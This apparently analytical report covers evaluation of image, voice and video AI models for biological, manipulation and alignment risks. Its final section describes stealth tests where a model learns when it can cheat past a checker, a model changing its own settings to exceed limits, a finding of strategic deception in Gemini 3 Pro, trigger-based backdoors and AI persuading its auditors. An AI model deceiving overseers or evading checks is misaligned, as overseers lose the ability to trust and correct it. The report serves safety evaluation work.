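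OpenAI's biological threshold uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline, so an image generator's help counts even if a strong language model is also available. Counting it also makes practical sense, because a language model that OpenAI treats as High has safeguards and should refuse the dangerous questions. For a person it has refused, the pictures again add 15 points. An image generator with modest knowledge and no biology filter could therefore be more useful to an attacker than a far more knowledgeable chatbot that refuses to help.

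The generator needs protection about as good as the language model's, because otherwise people will try to use it to get around the language model's safeguards. This is the best argument for the precautions on Images 2.5, and it holds even if the exam scores were accurate. The argument is weaker for cyber, because an attacker who got code as a picture would have to transcribe it, run it and fix its mistakes without the language model's help.

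A trial with novices could replace the invented numbers. Researchers could randomly assign people to get either written instructions or the same instructions with generated pictures, then have them carry out a safe procedure that takes skills similar to those a dangerous one would. If the pictures made no difference, developers could reasonably spend less on this risk. An expert's opinion of a finished infographic can't show whether it would help a novice, because the expert already knows how to do the work.

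## Assistants that take in images and sound

A person can also show a general assistant a photograph of a failed experiment and ask what went wrong. OpenAI tests its main assistants in every category on its list, but mostly with written questions. If images or sound let a model give more dangerous help than text alone, those tests understate the risk.

### Know-how that is hard to write down

Laboratory work depends partly on tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing a task or watching someone else do it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) give the examples of keeping a culture sterile and judging whether cells look healthy, which a protocol may ask a beginner to do without describing healthy cells. They suggest that demonstrations may teach such skills better than text.

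A model that can interpret photographs might supply some of this know-how. Novices often describe a failure badly because they don't know the technical terms or which details matter, but a photograph can record those details. Image input should therefore help novices most, and OpenAI's High threshold in biology is about help to novices. They still have to photograph the right thing, though, and a photograph can't give them manual skill. Some failures also don't show in a photograph, such as a tube containing the wrong DNA.

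GPT-4o already had some of this ability in 2024. OpenAI reported that the model could sometimes interpret contamination in a picture of bacterial growth, or identify a protein family from a picture of the structure. But it often misread scientific terms and DNA sequences, and often made mistakes on complicated figures with several panels. A beginner who relied on a wrong reading could spend days working on the wrong problem.

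OpenAI also uses written tests of what it calls tacit knowledge. For one of them, TroubleshootingBench, scientists with PhDs wrote out 52 protocols they had used and devised three questions about mistakes in each. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three models, answered 48.0 per cent correctly. The warning threshold was 36.4 per cent, the 80th-percentile score among 12 experts. The questions cover know-how that is not available online, but a written test can't measure how well a model helps with things the scientists could not put into words, such as the look of a dying culture.

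### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, published in April 2025, comes closer because many of its questions include a picture. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions. Each describes a laboratory problem in detail and lists four to ten statements about it. To get any credit, the person or model taking the test must select every true statement and no false ones. Someone guessing by coin toss would get a four-statement question right one time in 16 and a ten-statement question right one time in 1,024.

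The 36 virology experts whom SecureBio recruited averaged 22.1 per cent. OpenAI's older o3 model had already passed that level, scoring 44 per cent in this format. TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a page on a public tracking site, lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 48 per cent. In July 2026 OpenAI reported 55.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of 350 questions, while SecureBio measured 53.5 per cent in its own tests. With that many questions, a two-point difference is well within the margin of error.

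The all-or-nothing marking exaggerates the models' lead over the experts. If every question had six statements and mistakes were independent, an expert who judged 78 per cent of statements correctly would get all six right about 22 per cent of the time (0.78⁶). A model that judged 90.5 per cent correctly would get all six right about 55 per cent of the time. A lead of roughly 12 points on single statements would become more than 30 points on whole questions. The strict marking is still defensible, because one wrong step can ruin an experiment.

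These scores don't measure how much a model gains from the pictures, because OpenAI combines the results for questions with and without them. In the version of the test that SecureBio released in late July 2026, 172 of the 279 questions require an image. A model that scored 55.5 per cent overall on that version might have scored 70 per cent on the written questions and 46 per cent on those with pictures, or 45 and 62 per cent respectively. These two results would lead readers to opposite conclusions about how well the model interprets pictures.

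Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for only the 107 written questions. Beam, a language model that anyone can download, scored 52 per cent. GLM-5.2 scored highest of 13 such models, with 56.4 per cent, and experts scored 21.1 per cent. Reflection AI warns against treating these figures as scores on the full test, but they show that a model can far outscore experts on questions without pictures. The experts' average was about the same on the earlier set, which mixed written and picture questions. This suggests that experts did not find the picture questions much harder, although the two averages come from different versions of the test.

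A developer could measure how much the images help the model by asking the same 172 questions with and without them. If the score barely fell without the images, the text of the questions must have contained most of the information needed to answer them. A better comparison would replace each image with a beginner's description of it, since that is what a beginner would type into a model that accepts only text. Either comparison would cost much less than a laboratory study.

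### Beginners in a real laboratory

A high score doesn't show that a beginner would succeed with the model's help. Hong and colleagues tested this in the summer of 2025 with 153 people who had very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Both groups had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

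Together, the tasks resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence, but with harmless materials. The core steps were growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants received goals but no protocols, had to work out which materials to request, and could try as often as they liked.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, the trial could have missed a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 40.4 and 18.8 per cent. They calculated that, at the rate seen in the internet group, the trial had only a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of success.

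Individual tasks showed signs of a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (P = 0.059). The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. After seeing the results, the researchers pooled all five tasks in the trial and estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have somewhat reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

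Before the trial, all participants took a four-hour course on AI models that covered their vision tools. In the AI group, 60 per cent then uploaded images for analysis. The true share may be higher because the count excludes Claude, whose logs did not include uploaded files. People who uploaded more images were no more likely to succeed at cell culture (odds ratio 0.95, with an interval from 0.59 to 1.52).

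That result is weak evidence against a benefit from images. The researchers did not randomly assign who would send pictures, and people whose cells kept dying had the most reason to ask for help. The comparison could therefore hide a real benefit, because the people who uploaded the most pictures might have done even worse without them. The interval is also consistent with a moderate effect in either direction.

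Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. This fits the idea that beginners need to see laboratory work done properly, but it doesn't show that a model needs to see their own attempts. The trial therefore gives more support to demonstrations than to image input, which lets a model comment on a photograph of the beginner's work.

The study also shows that a model's virology score can differ greatly from the practical help it gives. Hong and colleagues chose the models partly for their results on the Virology Capabilities Test, on which o3, available to participants from the first day, had scored about twice the experts' average. The researchers point out that experts write such questions in technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask or recognise a wrong answer. In the picture questions, an expert has also already chosen a relevant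 image. In the DNA task, the models often gave participants incorrect sequences and reagents. These errors were among the participants' worst problems and did not involve interpreting images.

These were models from mid-2025, and SecureBio's figure for the best OpenAI model has since risen from 44 to 53.5 per cent. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate the worst that leading models could do. A new trial could randomly assign some people to send photographs and others to describe their problems in words. Cell culture would be a suitable task, since more than half of each group succeeded at it in 2025. Researchers would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between the 2025 groups.

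### Turning written tests into speech

Sound poses a different problem for testers because the existing tests were written as text. To test GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI converted many of them to speech with Voice Engine, its speech-generation program. GPT-4o replied to each spoken question, and OpenAI usually scored only the words of the reply. This method let the company compare the model's behaviour in speech and text.

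GPT-4o handled refusals about as well in speech as in text. Under OpenAI's content rules, 99 per cent of its replies to written requests were safe, compared with 100 per cent for spoken ones. It avoided needless refusals in 89 per cent of written cases and 91 per cent of spoken ones. OpenAI also tested the model with 27 English voices from speakers in a wide range of countries. Its scores on general knowledge and common sense were slightly, but not significantly, lower with these voices than with OpenAI's own system voices.

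The method has several limits, most of which OpenAI acknowledges. Equations and code make little sense when read aloud, so a model may answer wrongly only because the question was spoken. OpenAI's example of a bad spoken question is about operations on polynomials, and its good example asks how much more light a telescope gathers than an eye. OpenAI mostly avoided unsuitable questions, reasoning that users were unlikely to speak them. That is also reasonable for cyberattacks, because attackers can type code and have no reason to dictate it.

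Generated speech is also cleaner than real speech and may not include background noise, people talking over each other or changes of tone. Testers saw anecdotal signs that GPT-4o became less safe with poor recordings, background noise, echoes and interruptions. A refusal test in clear synthetic speech would miss this weakness, and a person trying to get around the safeguards could add noise on purpose. A transcript of the reply also leaves out any odd sounds the model makes.

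For catastrophic risk, OpenAI tested GPT-4o's abilities in text and repeated only the persuasion tests in audio. It concluded that voice did not meaningfully increase these risks. In biology this was probably correct, since a spoken question contains the same information as a written one and the same model answers it. Speech would mainly add the convenience of hands-free use. But the refusal results don't support the conclusion, because they measure whether the model will help, not how well it can. OpenAI was careful about this distinction in medicine, where it wrote that further work was needed to find out whether GPT-4o's strong written results would carry over to speech.

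Live video may matter more than sound, because a model could use a phone's camera feed to correct someone's technique during the work, whereas a photograph shows a failure only after it has happened. GPT-4o could take in video, and in the last phase of red-teaming, 65 testers used the phone app to speak to it and show it things in real time. OpenAI reported no catastrophic-risk test that used video.

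### What current cards report about pictures

Two years later, OpenAI's cards for its main models have a short section on vision that covers the model's behaviour, not its abilities. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI combined text and images into forbidden requests and measured how often the replies were safe. The requests covered hate, extremism, self-harm and erotic content, but not biological weapons or hacking. All three models gave safe replies at least 96.6 per cent of the time. On extremism, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 97.5 per cent, compared with 99.5 per cent for the older GPT-5.4 Thinking. That is five times the rate of unsafe replies, though OpenAI says the small declines in its table were not statistically significant.

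OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the first model that the company rated Critical for cyberattack. Its vision section uses the same kind of test, which OpenAI introduced with ChatGPT agent. Astra generally did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, apart from a decline on hate that was not significant. These results don't show whether Astra is any better than the model before it at diagnosing a failed experiment from a photograph.

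For GPT-5.6, the best evidence on that ability is in the biology section, where OpenAI lists seven biology tests of its own. It describes only the virology test as including pictures. The others use written questions, or data on proteins and DNA. OpenAI ran its set of hacking challenges on a computer without a graphical display. It also excluded conversations with images or sound when it used past ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often GPT-5.6 Sol would produce forbidden content.

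The vision tests also omit requests in which the text is harmless and only the image suggests danger, which could matter a great deal in biology. For example, a user might upload a photograph of a failed culture and ask what went wrong. Students ask the same question every day, and a harmless culture can look much like a dangerous one. A filter that read only the text would not flag the request, and the model might not be able to tell from the image whether the culture was dangerous. The label on a bottle or the earlier conversation might reveal the user's purpose, so a useful refusal test would include those clues and check whether the model combines them.

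### Which tests each form of input needs

An assistant that accepts images and sound needs tests in every category, but the developer doesn't have to repeat every test in every form of input. An attacker will use whichever form works best, so the developer needs to find the highest score for dangerous abilities and the lowest refusal rate across all forms. For example, if an assistant refused 99 per cent of dangerous requests in text but 90 per cent in noisy speech (invented figures), a persistent attacker would use noisy speech.

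Refusal tests should therefore cover weapons and hacking, as well as hate and sexual content, in text, images, speech and combinations of them. The GPT-4o work shows that developers can convert text tests to speech in bulk, and they could add background noise to the recordings with little extra effort.

Tests of ability can be more selective about which inputs they cover. Most work in cyberattack and AI research already consists of code, commands and written results, so images seldom give the model information it couldn't get from text. The main exception is software that a model can operate only by looking at the screen. For speech, evaluators need only compare the model's scores on a small sample of questions, asked both aloud and in writing. If the model does no better on the spoken versions, its written score can be used for both.

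Biology and chemistry are different because part of the evidence in a laboratory is visual. That is a good reason to expect image input to help a beginner, but there is little proof so far that it does. The virology scores mix written and picture questions, and the only large trial could not separate the effect of images from that of the models' other help. Until someone measures the effect of images separately, a developer should not rely on written tests alone to place an assistant that accepts images below a biology threshold. For GPT-5.6, which OpenAI already treats as High, better visual tests would mainly help in designing safeguards. They matter more for a model just below the threshold, because a slightly higher score with images could require the developer to add safeguards.

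## Manipulation by synthetic voices, pictures and video

Manipulation is the severe risk closest to what these models already do, because a voice model can talk someone into a bad decision and a video generator can fake a missile strike without any knowledge of biology. OpenAI and Google DeepMind disagree about whether to count manipulation as a catastrophic risk. OpenAI tracked persuasion from 2023 until April 2025, while Google DeepMind introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. The European Union's code for general-purpose models also covers manipulation.

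### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

OpenAI explained the removal in one paragraph of its April 2025 framework. It wrote that many of the challenges need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", and that persuasion risks do not fit the criteria for a tracked category. The company said it would instead rely on its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. It also cited its work with C2PA, an industry group that sets a standard for recording where a picture or video came from.

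OpenAI did not specify which of its five criteria persuasion fails. Severity is the most likely, because the paragraph stresses the framework's definition of severe harm, and a campaign that swung an election would not by itself cause deaths or economic damage on that scale. Persuasion may also fail measurability, which requires a test that closely tracks the potential for severe harm. Researchers can measure a shift in opinion, but a few points on a survey about public policy hardly track that potential. Novelty is a weaker objection than it looks, because a harm counts as new if older tools could not have produced it at the same scale or cost, and nobody could previously hold a million private conversations at once.

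OpenAI's framework still covers part of the manipulation risk under other names. The research category for long-range autonomy covers a model that carries out a long operation without human direction, "including successful social engineering attacks when needed". Another research category covers models that deceive the people or systems overseeing them. OpenAI therefore mainly removed persuasion of the public, which, unlike nuclear weapons, did not become a research category.

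### Google DeepMind's threshold and how it tests for it

Google DeepMind's critical level for manipulation covers only changes in belief and behaviour that occur "over the course of interactions with the model". Read literally, the threshold covers a phone call with a voice model but leaves out the main way a video generator could manipulate people, because someone who watches a fake video on a social network is not interacting with the model.

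Google DeepMind ran two kinds of test on Gemini 3 Pro. One measured how often the model tried to manipulate users, based on conversations with a simulated user and logs from real participants. The other measured whether it succeeded. In that study, 610 people in Britain either discussed a topic with a chatbot or read flashcards that argued for or against a position. The chatbot had instructions to win people over and a list of manipulative techniques it could use. Google DeepMind recorded participants' opinions before and after, and whether they would sign a petition or donate to a related cause.

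Gemini 3 Pro changed minds more often than the flashcards on most measures. It used manipulative techniques more often than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, but did not change minds significantly more often. The company concluded that the results were not near its alert thresholds, but did not give numbers for those thresholds.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes the method more fully and covers 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. It defines manipulation as influence that gets around a person's ability to reason, for example by misrepresenting facts, whereas rational persuasion offers evidence the person can weigh. Its measure of success does not separate the two, so a model that changed minds with honest arguments would also score highly.

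When told to manipulate, the model used at least one of eight techniques, such as appeals to fear or false urgency, in 30.3 per cent of its replies in conversations about public policy, compared with 8.8 per cent when it was given only a goal. How often it changed people's views on policy did not differ significantly between the two conditions. This is a problem for cheaper, automated tests, which can measure how often a model tries to manipulate but not whether the attempts would work on people. In one such test, *CogManip* (2026), an AI judge scored 13 language models for 15 manipulative strategies across 1,000 scenarios.

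Results also varied between countries and between policy, finance and health, so a developer cannot safely generalise from one British study. No ethical experiment can observe severe harm. Akbulut and colleagues' participants risked at most a small bonus, and researchers can only guess how behaviour at those stakes relates to behaviour in a war or a financial panic. The participants also typed their messages, so a developer that applied these results to a voice model would be assuming that speech makes no difference.

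### The GPT-4o voice studies

OpenAI tested speech directly in 2024, while it still tracked persuasion. More than 3,800 people took part, all from US states with safe Senate races, presumably so that the study could not affect a close one. They listened to a clip or held a conversation, and the voice they heard was either GPT-4o's or a human's. OpenAI then measured how far their hypothetical party preferences had moved, and surveyed them again a week later.

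| What participants heard | Immediate effect | Effect after one week |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-4o | 5.74% | 0.82% |
| Conversation with a person | 8.85% | 1.78% |
| Clip voiced by GPT-4o | 6.08% | −0.72% |
| Clip voiced by a person | 7.82% | 1.19% |

GPT-4o's conversations had 65 per cent as much effect on participants' opinions as human conversations, and its audio clips had 78 per cent as much as human clips. Most of the effect disappeared within a week, whether the speaker was a person or the model. OpenAI played participants clips of the opposing view only after the second survey, so those clips cannot have caused the decline. The negative figure for GPT-4o's clips in the second survey is probably noise rather than a backlash.

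Using thresholds set in advance, OpenAI rated GPT-4o's voice as low risk for persuasion and its text as just inside medium. These ratings don't show that the model was less persuasive aloud, because the text study used different topics and compared GPT-4o's articles and chatbots with articles by professional writers. The AI versions beat the professional articles in three of twelve comparisons. To learn what the voice adds, OpenAI would have had to give the same arguments to one group in speech and to another in writing. Its red-teamers had worried that false information might be more convincing in an emotional voice, but the system card reports no comparison of emotional and neutral speech.

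### AI against expert persuaders, in text

AI systems have since become more persuasive than skilled people, at least in typed conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, first published in June and since revised) reports four experiments in which AI systems and humans tried to persuade a total of 6,923 people. The human persuaders included members of the public, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, 56 elite debaters and professional canvassers. The debaters chose the policy issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

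The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points compared with a chat on a neutral subject, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters on the AI that had beaten them did not significantly improve their results. In a separate experiment, canvassers from a fundraising firm asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

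AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it gives. AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held AI to a debater's length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6). The average number of checkable claims in a conversation explained 89 per cent of the variation in persuasion between groups. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell when a partner was making things up.

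Speech should narrow this gap, because people talk much faster than they type and a voice model would take about two minutes to say 294 words at an ordinary 150 words a minute. Most listeners would interrupt a reply that long. A voice model could still fit more facts into each sentence than a human speaker, but Hackenburg and colleagues tested only text and leave speech and video as open questions. They cite earlier research in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text in political messages.

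### Experiments with voice and pictures

*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent experiment with spoken AI conversation. In it, 616 people in Britain rated on a scale from 0 to 10 whether feminism had gone too far. Some then talked aloud with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes, while a control group only recorded their own views. The researchers gave GPT-4o a position to maintain but did not tell it to persuade anyone.

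When GPT-4o argued that feminism had not gone far enough, participants' opinions moved towards that view by 0.96 points more than in the control group. When it argued the opposite, they moved the other way by 0.38 points. With no assigned position, it still moved them 0.37 points towards the feminist view. GPT-4o argued less directly for the anti-feminist position and changed the subject in 55 per cent of those conversations. Participants rated it about equally persuasive on either side, so people may be poor judges of how much a voice has influenced them.

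The study shows that a spoken conversation can shift opinions, but it had no typed version or human speaker for comparison, and it measured opinions only immediately afterwards. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) also found a persuasive effect in speech, but in only 24 people, who could read a transcript as they talked. A voice may not create a stronger bond than text, either. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a randomised trial of longer chatbot use in which people disclosed more about themselves and showed more emotion in text than in speech.

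Viewers cannot argue with a picture or video as they can with a chatbot. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that a typed conversation with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. In OpenAI's study of speech, however, GPT-4o's audio clips were slightly more persuasive than its conversations. If the typed result holds for other media, a single generated video should be less persuasive than a chatbot, unless its realism makes up for the lack of conversation.

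There is less evidence on images. In a study described in *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), people chose between two advertisements shown side by side, one by a person and one by an AI system. A preference for one advertisement does not show that it would change anyone's behaviour, and even a change of opinion may not show this. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared 15 combinations of model and conversation style, and the combinations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that led the most people to act.

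### From a fake to a catastrophe

Most of these experiments measured opinions, and a few also measured small actions, such as giving away part of a £1 bonus or signing a petition. Both are far from causing thousands of deaths, and the fastest route to that outcome anyone has proposed is a false alarm between nuclear powers. A leader would have to receive a fake, such as a video of an enemy general ordering a launch, and believe it or be unable to rule it out. The leader would then have to act before other sources contradicted it.

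The third step is the hardest for an attacker, because governments detect missiles with satellites and radar, which a fake video doesn't affect. A fake would probably do more damage earlier, by convincing officials that an attack was likely. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a satellite warning of incoming American missiles was false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles than the few on his screen. An officer who had spent the day watching convincing fake footage of American preparations might have believed the warning.

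The most alarming documented cases of fakes in crises did not involve AI. In November 2008, after gunmen attacked Mumbai, a caller posing as India's foreign minister reportedly threatened Pakistan's president with war, and Pakistan put its air force on high alert. In 2016, Pakistan's defence minister responded to a fake news article about an Israeli nuclear threat by reminding Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was also a nuclear power.

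The best-known synthetic fakes had smaller effects. In March 2022 hackers put a video on a Ukrainian broadcaster's website in which President Zelensky appeared to tell his soldiers to surrender. The video was clumsy, his government had warned the public to expect something like it, and he soon posted a denial. In May 2023 a generated picture of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on Twitter, and US share prices dipped briefly before officials denied the story.

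These cases make the route plausible, because senior people have believed fakes and acted on them. They also weaken the claim that AI creates a new danger, since the 2008 caller did not need a voice model. AI would mainly let more people make such calls, in more voices and languages. In each case someone checked before anything irreversible happened, but four cases are too few to estimate how often someone will check in time.

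Manipulation could also lead to catastrophe more slowly, through loss of control over AI. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a system with the wrong objectives could persuade the people who audit it, and *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) is about this danger. Realistic pictures add little to it if the auditors mostly read text and code. Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that persuasive AI could concentrate influence among those who already have money, or the companies that decide which positions their models will argue for, though they add that it could instead help small charities and grassroots activists. Concentrated influence could do lasting damage to a democracy, but it does not clearly fit OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

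OpenAI therefore had a reasonable case for taking public persuasion off the tracked list, but a weaker one for not making it a research category. Research categories are roughly meant for cases like this, where there is a plausible path to severe harm but no test that closely matches it. The two companies' positions are closer than their lists suggest, because Google DeepMind also calls its threshold exploratory. In practice, though, Google DeepMind still runs and publishes a test for its main language models, while OpenAI's framework no longer requires one, even for a voice model that can hold a natural conversation.

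### Persuasive power, volume and realism

A synthetic message can be dangerous because it is persuasive, because it is cheap to produce in huge numbers, or because people mistake it for a real recording. Developers need to test these properties separately, since a model's output can have one without the others. For example, the fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon fooled people without making any argument, and a chatbot can change people's minds even when they know it is a machine.

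Measuring persuasive power requires a randomised trial with real people. A trial of a voice model should include a group that reads the same arguments and a group that talks to a skilled person. It should measure actions as well as opinions, and survey participants again later. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

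The number of conversations a persuader can hold depends mostly on cost. At the debaters' basic pay of £30 an hour, a 14-minute conversation costs £7. If an AI conversation cost 10 pence (an invented figure), the same money would pay for 70. AI's effect per conversation was about 1.6 times the debaters', so price would matter far more than skill. *Artificial Influence* (2023) had already listed lower cost and freedom from fatigue as advantages of AI persuaders. A persuasion trial would not measure this danger, because a model could do worse than a debater in the trial and still reach 70 times as many people for the same money.

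Although these conversations are cheap, a campaign still needs people willing to have them. Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants to talk for a median of 14 minutes, and few voters would give a stranger's chatbot that long. Platforms can also block automated accounts. The useful measurement is therefore how many calls or videos one customer can produce before the developer's monitoring stops them. A developer could find this out by running a mock campaign against its own service.

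To test realism, testers can show people real and generated clips and ask them to pick out the fakes. A score near 50 per cent would mean viewers were guessing. For the crisis scenario, the viewers should include intelligence analysts and journalists, because they would be among the first to check a suspicious video, and they should have a few minutes to decide. Testers should also compress and re-upload the clips, since this can hide visual flaws and remove the metadata that OpenAI relies on to show where a video came from.

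### What a system card could report

A large laboratory could easily afford all of these tests. Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants about £12 an hour, so a trial with 1,000 people and 20-minute sessions would cost about £4,000 in payments, plus the cost of designing the trial and hiring human speakers. A card could give the effect for speech, text and human speakers, each with its margin of error, along with the score that would have worried the developer.

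Safeguards against impersonation are even easier to report. In rare cases during testing, GPT-4o unintentionally imitated the user's voice. OpenAI allowed the model only a few preset voices and ran a classifier that cut off the conversation if the model began to speak in another. In OpenAI's tests in English, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation, and 96 per cent of its alarms were correct. Similar figures for attempts to imitate heads of government and military commanders would be more relevant to a nuclear crisis than any persuasion score, and would also help against ordinary fraud.

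A developer cannot predict in a system card how far a fake will spread, whether a platform will label it, or whether an official will call the other side before reacting. OpenAI is right that these problems need solutions beyond a single company, such as provenance standards and reliable hotlines between governments. But how much a developer can control depends on its product. A company that only sells access to a voice model may never learn whom its customers call. xAI's chatbot posted pictures directly to a social network under the same owner, so xAI could measure how many people saw a false picture and limit how quickly it spread.

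## Alignment failures in models that draw, speak or move

In an alignment failure, a model causes harm by behaving in a way that neither its developer nor its user intended. In biology, hacking and manipulation, by contrast, developers mostly worry about people who use a model to do harm. Developers of language models test for the most serious alignment failures, in which a model deceives people, pursues a hidden goal or escapes human control. Such tests are of doubtful value for a model that only generates pictures.

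OpenAI used "alignment" in a weaker sense in its DALL·E 3 card, where it promised closer attention to how well image models fit "human value systems". The card describes several such failures. An early version sometimes produced suggestive pictures, especially of women, from innocent prompts such as one about a picnic in a park. ChatGPT also rewrote prompts to make the people in pictures more diverse, and once added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman to a prompt about a kingdom of potatoes. Voice models can fail in similar ways, as when GPT-4o unintentionally imitated a user's voice.

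These failures can occur without the model having a goal or concealing anything, and ordinary content tests can find them. Engineers also use "alignment" to mean how closely a picture matches its prompt, as in *Asynchronous Denoising Diffusion Models for Aligning Text-to-Image Generation* (2025), so a generator can be well aligned in that sense while drawing exactly what a criminal asks for.

### What scheming requires

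In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind defines scheming as "covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned objectives". To scheme, a model needs a goal that lasts across several steps, enough knowledge of its situation to tell when someone is checking, and a way to act. A model missing one of these can still do damage in other ways.

Google DeepMind tests for two abilities that correspond to parts of this list. Situational awareness is the ability to work out and use relevant details of the setting the model runs in, and stealth is the ability to get around basic oversight. The company argues that a model could cause severe harm by sabotaging code, research or decisions only if it had basic situational awareness and matched the best humans at stealth.

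In one stealth test, the model works in customer support and must close as many tickets as possible. Breaking the rules is faster, but another system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them, so the model scores best if it works out when it can cheat. In one situational awareness test, the model must write a longer answer than its settings allow, which it can do only if it notices the limit and changes the settings. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro solved one of four stealth challenges and three of eleven situational awareness challenges. Newer language models may well do better.

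The stealth tests give the model a devious objective, so they measure its ability to scheme rather than its tendency to do so. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google DeepMind still thought severe harm very unlikely, because the model was too weak at stealth and situational awareness. This is an inability argument about a leading language model, and it is much stronger for most image generators.

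### Each kind of model against the list

The entries in this table are judgements from the way each kind of model works, not test results.

| Kind of model | Lasting goal | Knowledge of its situation | Way to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate image or video generator | None beyond the current file | Almost none | The picture or clip |
| Image generator built into a language model | Possible within a conversation | Whatever the language model has | Pictures and text |
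| Image system that reasons and uses tools | Possible within a task | The same, plus what it finds by searching | Searches, tools and sets of pictures |
| Voice model that delegates | Possible within a call | Some, and more in the background model | Speech and delegated work |
| General assistant with tools | Possible over long tasks | Substantial | Code, tools and messages |
| Robot-control model | Usually the current task | Depends on its language part | Physical movement |
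| World model, which simulates surroundings | None of its own | Almost none | The simulated scene |

A separate generator such as DALL·E 3 starts each picture from fresh noise and keeps nothing from the last one, so it cannot behave well during a test in order to misbehave later. OpenAI thought DALL·E 3 did not meaningfully change the risk from tool use or self-replication, which was sound reasoning for that model, so its red-teamers did not concentrate on those areas.

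A generator could still have a hidden fault that looks like scheming. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes language models that misbehaved only when a trigger, such as a particular word, appeared in the request. Someone who tampered with an image generator's training data might similarly make it draw faulty wiring diagrams whenever a prompt named a certain company. That person, not the model, would have planned the fault, but tests with ordinary prompts would still miss it. Developers can look for it by checking who could alter the training data.

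### Video models that can plan

Video generators are acquiring the ability to plan, one of the abilities scheming would need. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) tested Google's Veo 3 on tasks it had not been trained to do. They gave it a starting picture and an instruction, such as to slide a red circle through a maze to a green one, and checked the eight-second video it generated. Veo 3 solved 78 per cent of five-by-five mazes in at least one of ten attempts. Veo 2, announced five months earlier, solved 14 per cent.

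Allowing ten attempts makes the model look more reliable than it is. If the attempts were independent, a model with a 14 per cent chance of solving each maze on a single try would solve 78 per cent of them within ten. The wording of the prompt also mattered a lot. When Veo 3 had to complete a symmetrical pattern, the best and worst prompts differed by 40 percentage points for recognisable shapes and 64 for random patterns. A tester who tried only one prompt could easily conclude that the model lacked the ability.

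Wiedemer and colleagues think the language model that rewrites Veo's prompts probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. For mazes, they checked that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably find the path from the picture alone, so it is likely that the video model did the planning. No one has evidence this good that Sora 2's video model works out its own answers to science questions.

Harder tests in 2026 gave less impressive results. *VGI-Bench* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested video models on 27 kinds of task, including mazes and untying knots, and judged the whole process as well as the ending. The best model, Seedance 2.0, scored 51.0 out of 100, while Sora 2 scored 36.7 and Veo 3.1 scored 32.0. Each score multiplies the progress a video made towards the goal by how well it kept to the rules, so it is not a success rate. The scores also partly reflect how the tasks were chosen, because the benchmark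 included a task only if at least one model had solved an easy example and at least one had failed.

*How Far Are Video Models from True Multimodal Reasoning?* (2026) reports success rates below 25 per cent on tasks that depend on logic and about zero on interactive tasks. The interactive result matters more for scheming, because a model that could not respond to changes would soon lose control of its plan. *ViGoR-Bench* (2026) describes an "Illusion of Reasoning" in which Sora 2 Pro scored 85.5 per cent for the visual quality of its working, but video models struggled with the logic of the tasks. *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* found that they struggle to follow long chains of cause and effect, an ability that any lasting scheme would require.

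A video model can sometimes plan a route through a small maze, but the user supplies the goal and the plan ends when the clip does. Better planning would not give the model a goal of its own or any information about who was testing it.

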